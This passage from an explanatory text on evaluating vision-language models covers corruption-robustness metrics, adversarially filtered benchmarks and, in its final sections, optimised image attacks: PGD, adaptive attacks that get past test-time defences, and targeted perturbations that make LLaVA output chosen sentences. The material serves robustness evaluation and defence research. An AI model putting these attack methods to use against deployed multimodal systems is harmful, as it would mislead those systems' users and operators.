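Many transformations have a random part, such as the position of each snowflake. Saxena and colleagues fix it with a *seed*, a number that determines the output of a random-number generator. Question number $i$ gets the seed

$$s_i = (1234 \times 1000003 + i) \bmod 2^{32}$$

All models therefore receive the same copy of a given image, while different images get different patterns. Otherwise one model might look better because its snow missed the dog. One seed per image gives only one pattern of snow, so a second set of seeds would show how much the result depends on the pattern. Cheng and colleagues also fix their seeds and save the copies as PNG files, which adds no compression faults.

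Each copy needs a record of its base image, the transformation, the severity, the seed and the correct answer. Evaluators need to know the base image to compare a copy with its original and to count how many distinct images the test set contains. The 115,577 copies of the MMBench items, for example, come from only 869 base images.

The evaluator then runs the model on the clean images, the transformed copies and the questions without images, using the same prompt and readout each time. For the no-image condition, Chen and colleagues replaced each picture with a white one, while Cheng and colleagues gave the model only the text. The two methods may give different baselines because a white rectangle is itself an unusual input that a model may try to describe.

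Some differences between runs may not be caused by the images. Saxena and colleagues set most models to always produce their most probable output, but the two Thinking models generate text with some randomness, so their answers can change even on identical input. Running the clean set twice measures how often their answers change.

### Comparing item by item

Total accuracy can hide most of what changes. For each item, the model may go from right to wrong (a harmful flip) or from wrong to right (a helpful flip), and the loss in accuracy is the difference:

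$$\Delta = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{copy}} = \text{Flip}^{+} - \text{Flip}^{-}$$

where $\text{Flip}^{+}$ is the share of all items with a harmful flip and $\text{Flip}^{-}$ the share with a helpful one. At high severity on MMBench, these averaged 6.3% and 1.8%, a net loss of 4.6 points before rounding. On MMMU-Pro they were 4.5% and 2.8%. The net loss there is only 1.7 points, although 7.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or back. Many helpful flips are a sign that the model was guessing, since a worse picture rarely helps anyone to see.

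Readers can also use the formula to catch reporting errors, because a loss can't exceed the share of harmful flips. For strong brightness changes on MMBench, Saxena and colleagues report an average loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models but harmful flips of only 3.1%. They tested both darkening and brightening, so the two figures may come from different conditions.

### From accuracy to robustness scores

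The simplest measure is the *accuracy drop*, $\Delta$, in percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the clean MMBench questions correctly and 60.0% when the images were enlarged by a factor of six, a drop of 30.2 points. This is also its *worst-case drop*, the largest across all 133 conditions in VLM-RobustBench. Adding conditions can increase the worst-case drop but never reduce it, so this figure is not comparable with the worst of the 15 conditions in OCR-Robust.

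A drop of 30.2 points is large, but its meaning depends on how much the model was gaining from the images in the first place. Saxena and colleagues define *visual gain* as clean accuracy minus no-image accuracy. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench it was 48.2 points, so the model would get about 42% right from the text alone. *Relative corruption error* (RCE) divides the drop by the gain:

$$\text{RCE} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{copy}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}} = \frac{30.2}{48.2} \approx 63\%$$

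An RCE of 0% means the change did no harm, and an RCE of 100% means the model does as badly as it would without an image. On this scale, enlarging the images removed almost two thirds of the benefit of having them.

RCE becomes unstable when the visual gain is small. The average gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models can answer many questions from the text. Two conditions pushed the RCE of Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro above 100%, and Saxena and colleagues call them truly adversarial. Each lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, or 24 questions if the total is 324, so the model's visual gain must have been even smaller. Averaged over all conditions, the same model's RCE was −6.8%, so it did slightly better on damaged images than on clean ones. One would expect both results from a model that hardly uses the images on this benchmark, so they show little about its robustness.

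*Mean corruption error* (mCE), which comes from ImageNet-C, compares a model's errors with those of a reference model. For each transformation, the evaluator adds up the model's error rates over the severities and divides by the same sum for the reference, then averages the ratios over all transformations. On MMBench the reference is Gemma 3, which had the lowest clean accuracy at 85.3%. For enlargement, the error rates of Qwen3-VL-8B at the three severities were 11.6%, 24.0% and 40.0%, and those of Gemma 3 were 17.2%, 29.9% and 46.8%, so the ratio is

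$$\frac{11.6 + 24.0 + 40.0}{17.2 + 29.9 + 46.8} \approx 81\%$$

Qwen3-VL-8B had an mCE of 70.8% averaged over all 49 transformations. Nearly all of its lead over Gemma 3 was already present on clean images, where it made 67% as many errors, so the mCE is little evidence of greater robustness.

This is why the measures rank models differently. Qwen3-VL-4B has the best mean RCE of the nine models on MMMU-Pro, because damaging the images does not lower its accuracy on average. But its mCE of 98.9% is close to that of the reference model, because it gets most of the questions wrong with or without damage. A user who wants the fewest errors should look at accuracy on the copies, which mCE summarises. RCE suits a developer who wants to know how much of the visual information survives, if the visual gain is large. Both measures are computed from the table of accuracies and do not replace it.

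Such a table can also show where an improvement disappears. On clean MMMU-Pro questions, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which uses extended reasoning, scored 50.0%, about 15 points above the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B at 35.2%. When the images were enlarged by a factor of six, the two models scored 26.9% and 26.3%, so extended reasoning made almost no difference.

### When the picture contains text

OCR-Robust uses the same paired design for a task in which a small visual error can change the answer. A model that misreads one digit will compute the wrong total however well it reasons. Cheng and colleagues tested 18 systems, including the proprietary GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, on 482 questions about documents, receipts, signs and similar images, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Two of the systems were pipelines, in which one program extracts the text and a language model answers from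 that text alone.

The researchers measure the worst case mainly by *worst-case retention*, the lowest accuracy over the 15 transformed conditions divided by clean accuracy. It averaged 0.83 on the documents and similar images but 0.68 on the charts, tables and diagrams. Colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue parts of the image a few pixels apart, was one of the main causes of the difference. At its highest severity, several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy on the charts, tables and diagrams.

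Retention alone is a poor basis for choosing a system. In the following results for charts, tables and diagrams, the last column is the product of the two before it:

| System | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | 0.860 | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 0.717 | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | 0.624 | 48.8% |
| Text extraction (PaddleOCR-VL-1.5) with GPT-5.1 | 26.4% | 0.805 | 21.2% |

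Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy of all 18 systems on these images, but in its worst condition it scored well below Gemini-3-Flash. The pipeline with GPT-5.1 retained more of its accuracy than GPT-5.2 did, but its clean accuracy was low to begin with.

Cheng and colleagues report that proprietary models lead in overall robustness, but this describes Gemini-3-Flash better than the proprietary models as a group. On documents and similar images, GPT-5.2 had a lower worst-case retention than several open models, including Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-32B.

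Real photographs often have several faults at once, and separate tests of two faults may not predict their combined effect. In a small experiment with GPT-5.1 on documents and similar images, Cheng and colleagues found that combining pixelation with snow lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, almost twice the sum of the separate losses. Combining elastic deformation with snow produced a loss about one and a half times the sum, while several other pairs produced less than the sum. These results are preliminary because the experiment used only one model and one severity.

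### Do simulated faults resemble real ones?

A program that blurs a sharp photograph only approximates the blur from a moving camera. Qiu and colleagues made a preliminary check with 4,913 images from RealBlur, which pairs real blurred photographs with sharp reference images. They added simulated motion blur to the sharp images, then compared the sharp, real-blur and simulated-blur groups using Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the average and spread of features that a neural network extracts from two collections of images. A smaller distance means the collections are more alike.

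| Collections compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and simulated blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and simulated blur | 26.8 |

Simulated blur was closer to real blur than the sharp images were, but its distance from real blur was still about 70% of theirs. Qiu and colleagues call the simulation a faithful approximation, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The check also covers only one type of blur at one severity, and real and simulated snow or glare may differ more.

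FID also compares collections of images, whereas a robustness test checks a model's answers. Two blurs with similar statistics could hide different details and so cause errors on different questions. A direct test would ask a model the same question about a sharp photograph, its simulated blurred copy and a real blurred photograph of the same scene, then count how often the model errs on both blurred versions and how often on only one. As a step in this direction, Qiu and colleagues plan to collect real noisy, blurred and rainy photographs, have GPT-4o write questions about them, and have human experts correct the answers.

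## How are hard examples found or written without a transformation?

Transformed copies reveal only weaknesses to faults the evaluator thought of in advance. VLMs also fail on sharp, ordinary photographs, including on questions most people find easy, and there is no list of those failures. Evaluators can look for them by filtering a large collection for items existing models get wrong, asking people to write questions that a running model can't answer, or building minimal pairs.

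### Keeping the items that models fail

Evaluators can find hard examples by discarding the inputs a model gets right and having people check the rest. ImageNet-A, a 2019 set of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, set the pattern for this kind of filtering. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung et al., 2026) reports that the filter required more than an error, keeping a photograph only if ResNet-50 gave the correct class a probability below 15%. People still classify about 90% of the images correctly.

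The computer does most of the searching, so the method takes little human effort. The examples it finds can become easier for later models, which don't share all of ResNet-50's weaknesses. In tests by Jia and colleagues, versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist optimised attacks scored 34.2%, far above DenseNet-121's 2% but below standard CLIP. Training against optimised attacks had therefore not helped with these examples.

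### Writing questions against a live model

People can write questions that expose new failures, while a filter can only find failures already in the collection. The writer looks at an image, types a question with its correct answer, and immediately sees the model's answer. If the model is right, the writer tries again. For the snapshot of the dog on the lawn, the writer might start with "Is there a dog?", get a correct answer, and end up with "Is the dog's tail touching the grass?". Other people then need to confirm the writer's answer, because a model can also seem to fail when the question is ambiguous or the writer's answer is wrong.

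According to *NaturalBench* (2024), two visual question-answering benchmarks from 2021 used this procedure, and Adversarial NLI and Dynabench did the same for language models. The procedure is laborious because someone has to train the writers and each usable question may take several attempts. Writers may also find a trick that works and repeat it, so a thousand questions could reveal only a few distinct weaknesses in the model.

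### Minimal pairs that a text-only model can solve

The third method builds each example around a contrast. Many tests of *compositionality*, the ability to tell who did what to whom and which property belongs to which object, use this method. They show a model one picture with a true caption and a false one that uses nearly the same words, so recognising the objects isn't enough to pick the true caption. For the snapshot, the captions might be "a brown dog on a green lawn" and "a green dog on a brown lawn".

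Anyone can choose correctly in this example without the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found the same fault in the main compositionality benchmarks of the time. Programs had produced many of the false captions by swapping or replacing words, and the results were often absurd or ungrammatical. Text-only models that scored sentences for plausibility or grammar could pick the true caption, and they outscored the VLMs that these benchmarks were supposed to test.

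To fix this, they had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions, such as "a brown dog on a green sofa", and people checked them. They then removed items until the two text-only models preferred the true caption about as often as the false one, which is close to chance. This works against the biases that those two models can detect. A stronger language model might detect others, so evaluators should run a current text-only model on such a set before using it.

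### Two photographs and two questions

*NaturalBench* deals with the same fault by adding a second image. Each test item is a group of two photographs and two questions, and each question has opposite answers for the two photographs. An invented group:

| | Photograph 1: a dog lying on a lawn | Photograph 2: a dog leaping on a lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Is the dog lying down? | yes | no |
| Are all four paws off the ground? | no | yes |

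The benchmark's developers built most of the groups automatically from photographs that already had captions. They used the following procedure for Flickr30K, one of their two main sources.

1. *Find pairs of photographs that models confuse.* Let $S(i, t)$ be the similarity that a matching model such as CLIP gives to image $i$ and caption $t$. The model confuses two captioned photographs $(i_0, t_0)$ and $(i_1, t_1)$ when
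$$\min\{S(i_0, t_0),\, S(i_1, t_1)\} < \max\{S(i_0, t_1),\, S(i_1, t_0)\}$$
In words, at least one wrong combination scores higher than at least one right one. The developers kept pairs that both CLIP and another VLM, BLIP-2, confused, which gave about 2,000 pairs. Annotators threw out some 800 in which one caption fitted both photographs.
2. *Write the questions.* GPT-4 received the two captions, without the photographs, and wrote one question with the answer "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. It also wrote multiple-choice questions with two options.
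3. *Check the answers.* Two annotators looked at each photograph and chose between the two answers and "Unanswerable". A question survived only if both picked the intended answer. Among the rejects was "Is the motorcyclist wearing a red and white uniform?", to which the answer was "yes" for both photographs.

With a second source of longer captions, this produced 7,600 English image-question combinations in 1,900 groups. Annotation took about 500 hours at 14 dollars an hour and cost roughly 7,000 dollars.

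The main score, *group accuracy*, gives a point only when all four answers in a group are right. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer gets a point with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} = 6.25\%$$

A system that ignores the pictures can't do better. If it says "yes" to the first question with probability $p$, whichever photograph it is shown, it is right about both photographs with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4. The same holds for the second question. A system that always gives the same answer to the same question gets exactly half of the individual answers right but scores no points. The second question guards against a model that gives one answer per photograph regardless of the question.

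The developers also tested this by training GPT-3.5 on half of the questions and answers, without images, and testing it on the other half. It scored well above chance on six older benchmarks, matching a VLM trained with the images on some of them, but stayed at chance on *NaturalBench*. Training a text-only model is a stricter check than the no-image baseline because the model can also learn the question writers' habits. In MME, one of the six, the answer to "Does this artwork exist in the form of a painting?" is "yes" 97.5% of the time, which no model could know from common sense.

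### Reading a group score

In the original 2024 results, GPT-4o had a group accuracy of 39.6% and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 had 14.8%, compared with 92.1% for people. A later revision added two models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 47.3% and OpenAI's o3 with 55.1%. These two figures are slightly uncertain because they don't quite equal the weighted average of the scores on the benchmark's four parts (for o3, that average is 54.8%). The published results don't include the leading models of 2026.

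A group counts as correct only if all four answers are correct, which turns o3's 14% error rate on individual questions into a 45% failure rate on groups. It answered 86.1% of the individual questions correctly, and if its errors were independent, its group accuracy would be 0.861⁴, or 55.0%, almost exactly the reported figure. By contrast, LLaVA-1.5's individual accuracy of 68.9% would give 22.5% under independence, well above its actual 14.8%. A model that gives the same answer to a question for both photographs would produce such a shortfall, because it gets one answer right and one wrong each time. Evaluators should therefore publish both individual and group accuracy.

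The developers examined this habit by reading the probabilities of the two answers and adjusting the decision threshold separately for each group, so that the model gave each answer exactly twice. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. Part of the gain comes from an easier task, because there are only six ways to give each answer twice and guessing now scores 1/6, or 16.7%. The method also relies on knowing the pairing, which no user would. When the developers instead chose a single threshold for the whole benchmark, GPT-4o reached only 40.7%. The model often ranks the four combinations in a group correctly, but no single threshold turns those rankings into correct answers across groups, so this problem is harder to fix than MedGemma-27B's misplaced threshold on chest X-rays.

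Newer tests suggest that current models still sometimes answer from common sense rather than from the image. *CDH-Bench* (2026) measures hallucination driven by common sense and scores each model in two conditions, apparently commonsense images and counterfactual ones. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 93.3% in the commonsense condition and 63.7% in the counterfactual one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and 90.3%. A test with only commonsense images would have put GPT-5.4 ahead. Scores also vary by type of task in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 84.1% in one category but score 55.8% and 66.3% in another.

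### The dispute over selecting by failure

Critics first object that choosing test items because a model fails on them is unfair to that model. Suppose models A and B each get 1,000 of 10,000 items wrong, and 500 of those items are the same. If the evaluator keeps only the 1,000 items that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although both score 90% on the full collection.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, add that this kind of selection removes whatever the selecting model already does well, so the set no longer covers the whole task and won't reveal when a new model fails on the easy part. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested the practice on language tasks with 18 selecting models. The ranking of the evaluated models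 was unstable and depended heavily on which model selected the items. The filter also favoured items on which human annotators disagreed.

Selecting the items where a model disagrees with the label concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 200 of 10,000 yes-or-no items have the wrong label, and a model answers 95% of all questions correctly. It disagrees with the label on 490 of the 9,800 correctly labelled items, where it is wrong, and on 190 of the 200 mislabelled ones, where it is right. Of the 680 items that the filter keeps, 28% are mislabelled, compared with 2% of the original collection, so a perfect model would score only 72% on the filtered set.

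Defenders reply that random sampling wastes effort once models are good, because most items that people check will be ones that every model gets right. *NaturalBench* has the relevant comparison. Its developers also had GPT-4 write questions about randomly paired photographs from Flickr30K:

| Model | Group accuracy, confused pairs | Group accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.3% | 72.5% |
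| InternLM-XC2-7B | 29.0% | 84.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral-7B) | 15.9% | 86.0% |
| BLIP-3 | 15.2% | 69.0% |

For LLaVA-NeXT, 100 confused pairs yield 84 failures and 100 random pairs yield 14, so the search finds about six times as many failures per hour of checking. But the table also supports the critics, because GPT-4o came first of the seven models in the full comparison on the confused pairs and second to last on the random ones. The developers don't explain the reversal. Faulty questions could have contributed, since the developers describe human checks for the benchmark itself but don't say whether anyone checked the random questions.

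Both sides can be right, because they have different uses in mind. A filtered set is an efficient way for a developer to find failures to study, provided the labels are sound. Someone who wants to know which model to buy, or how often it will fail, needs other evidence as well.

### Selecting items whose answers change

A filter can select for changed answers instead of errors. In *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built BENCH-C, a test of 13 VLMs on 19 types of corruption. They kept the items on which a model's answer changes when the image is damaged, because they wanted items that separate robust models from fragile ones.

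They drew about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks and applied every corruption at five severities. Three small selector models, MoonDream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B, answered each version. For one item, one corruption and one selector, the inconsistency of the five answers is

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k^2}{1 - 1/K}$$

where $K$ is the number of options and $\pi_k$ is the share of the five answers that went to option $k$. If a selector answers A, A, A, B, B to a question with four options, the value is (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) / 0.75 = 0.64. If it answers A every time, the value is 0. The average over all corruptions and selectors is the item's *discriminative power*. They dropped items with a value of zero, added a term that favours variety in images and questions, and kept the 849 items with above-average scores.

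The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the selection removes items that the selectors always get wrong as well as those they always get right. Sui and colleagues say that they didn't aim for difficult items. However, the selection does favour questions the selectors guessed on, since guesses change easily.

BENCH-C results can't be read as failure rates for the source benchmarks or for ordinary use. The set leaves out most of the items on which damage made little difference to the three small models used for selection, and the published averages give extra weight to the items with the highest discriminative power. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, lost 11.5 points of accuracy on BENCH-C. If it had lost nothing on the discarded items, its loss over the whole pool of 4,000 would have been about 2.4 points, ignoring the weights. The true loss could be higher, because a larger model may be unstable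 on items where the small ones were stable, and measuring it would require testing the model on the discarded items.

Sui and colleagues also report that models with higher clean accuracy tend to be more fragile. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, and the largest loss, while Emu3-Chat started at 35.2% and lost 4.1 points. But Emu3-Chat started closer to chance, so it had fewer points to lose. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and Emu3-Chat would have lost about 40% of its margin over guessing, compared with about 28% for Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen2.5-VL still scored much higher on the damaged images, 55.2% against 31.1%.

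Their second measure, the *Robustness Alignment Score*, also depends on the model's confidence. For each answer, they measure how far the probability of the chosen option is from 1 if the answer is right, or from 0 if it is wrong. The score falls when damage widens this gap, with small extra penalties for certain combinations of confidence and error. It can rank models differently from accuracy loss. Falcon2-VLM lost the least accuracy but came third, behind mPLUG-Owl3 and Emu3-Chat. Because the score is computed on the same selected and weighted items, it has the same limits as an estimate of performance in ordinary use.

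### Reducing the bias

Some tests, such as REALIS, avoid the problem because their hard images were chosen without any model's predictions. Evaluators who do use predictions can take several precautions against it.

Using *several models to select items* spreads the disadvantage among them. In the example above, keeping every item that A or B gets wrong gives 1,500 items, on which both score 33%. If only the items that both get wrong are kept, both score zero. Under either rule, a third model with the same overall accuracy scores higher than A and B if it shares few of their errors, so the selecting models and closely related ones shouldn't be ranked with the rest.

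Excluding only the model used to select the examples may not be enough to make an evaluation fair. *NaturalBench* also turns its confused pairs of photographs into a matching test, in which guessing scores 16.7%, and excludes the CLIP model that helped find the pairs. Several other CLIP models still scored below chance, including one from OpenAI at 12.2%, while the largest SigLIP model reached 42.1%. A model that was merely weak should score near chance, so the lower scores suggest that these models share the selecting model's errors. Many text-generating VLMs use a CLIP image encoder and could inherit the same disadvantage.

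*Human relabelling* deals with wrong labels. The annotators shouldn't see the original label or the model's answer, and they need a way to mark questions that have no clear answer. A separate group should then take the finished test. On *NaturalBench*, three such people answered 97.5% of the questions correctly. The other 2.5% includes their own mistakes and any remaining label errors, so bad labels probably explain only a small part of o3's 13.9% error rate.

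*A random sample* from the same collection shows what the filter did to the scores. The questions must go through the same writing and checking, or the comparison mixes selection with quality. If the filter kept a share $w$ of the collection, and the evaluator also tests a random sample of the items it discarded, accuracy on the whole collection is approximately

$$\text{Acc} = w \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{kept}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{Acc}_{\text{discarded}}$$

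A model that scores 40% on the kept fifth of the collection and 95% on the rest has an overall accuracy of 84%. This figure estimates accuracy on the collection, which may differ from the images users will supply.

*DatBench* (2026) publishes this kind of comparison, reporting scores on its selected items, on a fuller version, and on the original datasets. For Qwen3-VL-2B, selection lowered the score in one group of tasks from 72.8% on the original data to 42.2%, and raised it in another from 76.2% to 90.3%. Without the original scores, readers couldn't tell whether selection had raised or lowered a result.

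## What changes when an attacker optimises the image?

An attacker who optimises an image creates a new input that makes the model fail, rather than selecting one from an existing collection. To measure a model's resistance, an evaluator has to run the same kind of search. A poor search misses failures and makes the model look more resistant than it is.

### The search and its limit

The attacker needs a *loss*, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. In notation close to that of Su and Balogh (2025) in *ATAC*, he looks for

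$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y)$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer, $\delta$ the change to the pixels and $\varepsilon$ the limit on its size. On a yes/no question the model errs once the probability of the right word falls below 0.5, which is when this loss passes log 2, about 0.69. The loss is more useful to the attacker than the answer itself because it changes gradually, so he can see whether a change that hasn't yet flipped the answer is at least a step in the right direction.

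A digital photograph stores red, green and blue values from 0 to 255 for each pixel. A limit of 4/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image, but each by at most 4, so a red value of 120 must stay between 116 and 124. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes changes of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and says that a user could notice 4/255 when paying close attention. Some tests instead limit the total size of the change, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

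An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so nobody can try every permitted change. The usual shortcut is *projected gradient descent* (PGD):

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how the loss would respond to a slight change in each colour value.
3. Move every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
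4. Pull back any value that has crossed the limit, then return to step 2.

As a formula, with step size $\gamma$ and $\Pi$ for the pulling back,

$$x^{t} = \Pi\big(x^{t-1} + \gamma \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t-1}, y))\big)$$

Su and Balogh reduced CLIP's average accuracy on 13 classification datasets from 62.6% to 0.1% with only ten steps of 1/255, within a limit of 4/255. Models that write answers are no safer. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's image encoder, on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% on clean images to 0.0% at 4/255.

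### What a test has to declare

Accuracy under attack means little unless the evaluator states what the attacker knew, how much effort they could spend, how much they could change the image, and what they were trying to achieve.

Attacks succeed far more often when the attacker has access to the model or its training data. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions* (2020), Evtimov, Howes and colleagues attacked older models that classify pictures together with text. With full access to the model, they overturned 98% of previously correct answers. With only the training data, they overturned 44%, and with neither, 12 to 17%. Random noise of the same size overturned 5 to 8%.

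The effort of an attacker who can see the model's gradients is measured by the number of optimisation steps and restarts. An attacker who sees only the model's outputs has to learn from repeated queries, so the report should state how many queries were allowed per image and whether the model returned probabilities or just an answer.

The size of the change needs both a limit and the way of measuring it, and one limit isn't enough. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) points out that defences for CLIP usually apply a correction suited to a narrow range of limits, although nobody knows the attacker's limit in advance. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports an accuracy of 78.8% for one such defence, TTC, under a single-step attack with a limit of one level, and 26.3% under 100 steps with a limit of four. (Both settings changed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them did the damage.)

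An attacker may accept any wrong answer or insist on a particular one. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, on 25 images each, with perturbations of at most 4/255. They succeeded every time with the ordinary image encoder and never with an encoder trained to resist attacks. But when any wrong answer would do, LLaVA's accuracy on VQAv2 with the resistant encoder fell from 68.3% to 30.5%, a weakness that testing only for chosen sentences would have missed.

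### Stored files of attacked images

It would be convenient to attack a set of images once, save them and test every new model on the file. The result would not be the new model's worst-case accuracy, which is

$$A(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the model's decision $f$ is correct and 0 if not, so an image counts as correct only if the model is right under *every* permitted change. The file holds one permitted change per image. A model that is right under that change may be wrong under another, so its score on the file is an upper bound on $A(\varepsilon)$.

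The bound can be very loose. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to fool ordinary LLaVA, then gave them to the version with the resistant encoder. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The resistant version scored 105.3 on these stored images, about the same as its 102.4 on clean ones, but only 40.9 when they attacked it directly.

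Research on CLIP defences nevertheless relies heavily on this kind of reuse. *Test-time defences* try to repair each image, or how CLIP processes it, as it arrives, without changing the model's training. In the standard test, described in *Beyond False Stability* (2026), researchers attack CLIP without any defence and then run the same images through each defence. *R-TPT* (2025), which introduces a defence of that name, argues that this is realistic because attackers work with open models and don't know what defence the victim has added. That may be true of some attackers, and a report can make the assumption if it says so, but the assumption is fragile for a published defence.

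### Attacking the defence as well

An *adaptive* attack takes the defence into account. Su and Balogh designed two against their own defence, ATAC, and published the damage.

The defence ATAC mirrors the image, rotates it by four angles, and compares CLIP's vector for the image with the vectors for the five copies. On attacked images, the differences tend to point the same way. If they agree closely enough, ATAC shifts the image's vector along their average before CLIP picks a label. Against images made to fool undefended CLIP at a perturbation limit of 4/255, ATAC averaged 76.7% accuracy on six datasets. Su and Balogh then optimised the images against CLIP and ATAC together, favouring changes that would trigger the correction and still leave the final label wrong. At the same limit, accuracy fell to 7.2%. Under an attack designed to avoid triggering the correction, accuracy was 24.3%. Accuracy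 with TTC, an older defence, fell from 16.5% to 1.3% under the stronger of two attacks adapted to it.

All the adaptive results are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that Su and Balogh used only about 240 images per dataset. Even with so few images, sampling error can't explain a fall of 69 points. Su and Balogh call the remaining 7.2% "nontrivial robustness", but the attack ran for only ten steps, and a longer one might have reduced that figure further.

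*T-VSS* (2026) provides an independent check on R-TPT, together with results for another defence, TTP, and its own. These are accuracies on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, with one version of CLIP (ViT-B/16):

| Defence | PGD, ignoring the defence | AutoAttack, ignoring the defence | PGD through the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 44.6% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| TTP | 47.2% | 26.7% | 0.9% |
| T-VSS | 50.6% | 45.1% | 4.0% |

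AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, reverses the order of R-TPT and TTP without using any knowledge of the defences, so a ranking based on PGD alone would have been unreliable. The perturbation limit was 4/255 in the first column, and *T-VSS* doesn't restate it for the last column.

These defences use 64 versions of each image, 63 of them randomly altered, so the gradient differs from one run to the next. An attacker can average over this randomness, a method called *expectation over transformation*. In *T-VSS*, each step used a single random set of 64 versions. Averaging over several sets per step would give a steadier gradient and perhaps lower accuracy further.

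With a different image encoder, ResNet-50, the T-VSS defence still had 40.1% accuracy under the adaptive attack. However, the usual ResNet-50 tests let the attacker change each pixel value by at most 1/255. If the adaptive test used this smaller limit, it may explain much of the difference between the encoders' results.

### Signs of a weak attack

Some results are impossible for a true worst case, and an evaluator can spot them without knowing how the defence works. Su and Balogh report the following accuracies for ATAC on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 equally common classes:

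| Attack | Limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.7% |
| PGD on undefended CLIP | 1/255 | 64.2% |
| PGD on undefended CLIP | 4/255 | 86.3% |
| PGD on undefended CLIP | 127.5/255 | 95.1% |
| The same, stopped at CLIP's first error | 4/255 | 44.5% |
| The same, aimed at a chosen wrong label | 4/255 | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, avoiding the correction | 4/255 | 11.3% |
| Adaptive, triggering the correction | 4/255 | 5.8% |

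Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged, yet here it appears to be more than 30 points higher. It also can't rise as the limit increases, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255. At a limit of 127.5/255, half the full range, the attacker can turn every pixel mid-grey. All the images then look the same and receive the same label, so the true worst-case accuracy is at most 1%. The attack that left accuracy at 95.1% missed this change, even though finding it requires no search.

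Su and Balogh noticed the anomaly and explain it convincingly. PGD pushes the image's vector directly away from the correct label, and ATAC estimates the direction of the push and reverses it. A harder push therefore gives ATAC a clearer signal. An attack that stops early or aims at a particular wrong label gives a weaker signal, and accuracy drops.

An evaluator should plot accuracy against the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. As the limit increases, accuracy should fall towards zero, or at least to the score from always giving the same answer. The evaluator should also plot accuracy against the number of search steps. Accuracy shouldn't rise with more steps, since the attacker can always keep the best change found so far. If it is still falling at the largest number tried, the search was too short. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence,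 attacks with 500 steps were much less successful than those with the 10,000 they finally used.

An attack used to test a defence should also break the undefended model. *PDA* (2026) reports that its defence kept accuracy on VQA-v2 questions between 0.72 and 0.75 as the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 8/255, and between 0.70 and 0.74 under three adaptive attacks. But the undefended model still scored 0.39 at 8/255, whereas LLaVA scored zero at 4/255 in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. The two sets of tests may differ in model and scoring, but withstanding an attack that leaves an undefended model with 39% accuracy is weak evidence that a defence works.

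Some published defences hold up under their own developers' adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports a score of 94.2% for its defence, DBD, in one adaptive setting on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. However, about 81% of the attacked images still exceeded DBD's detection threshold, so the attack may have done little to evade the detector. When *T-VSS* compared DBD with other defences on the same dataset, DBD scored 98.8% on attacked images and 90.4% on clean ones. As with ATAC, the score was higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which should be impossible. DBD may be a good defence, but an attack designed by other researchers would be better evidence.

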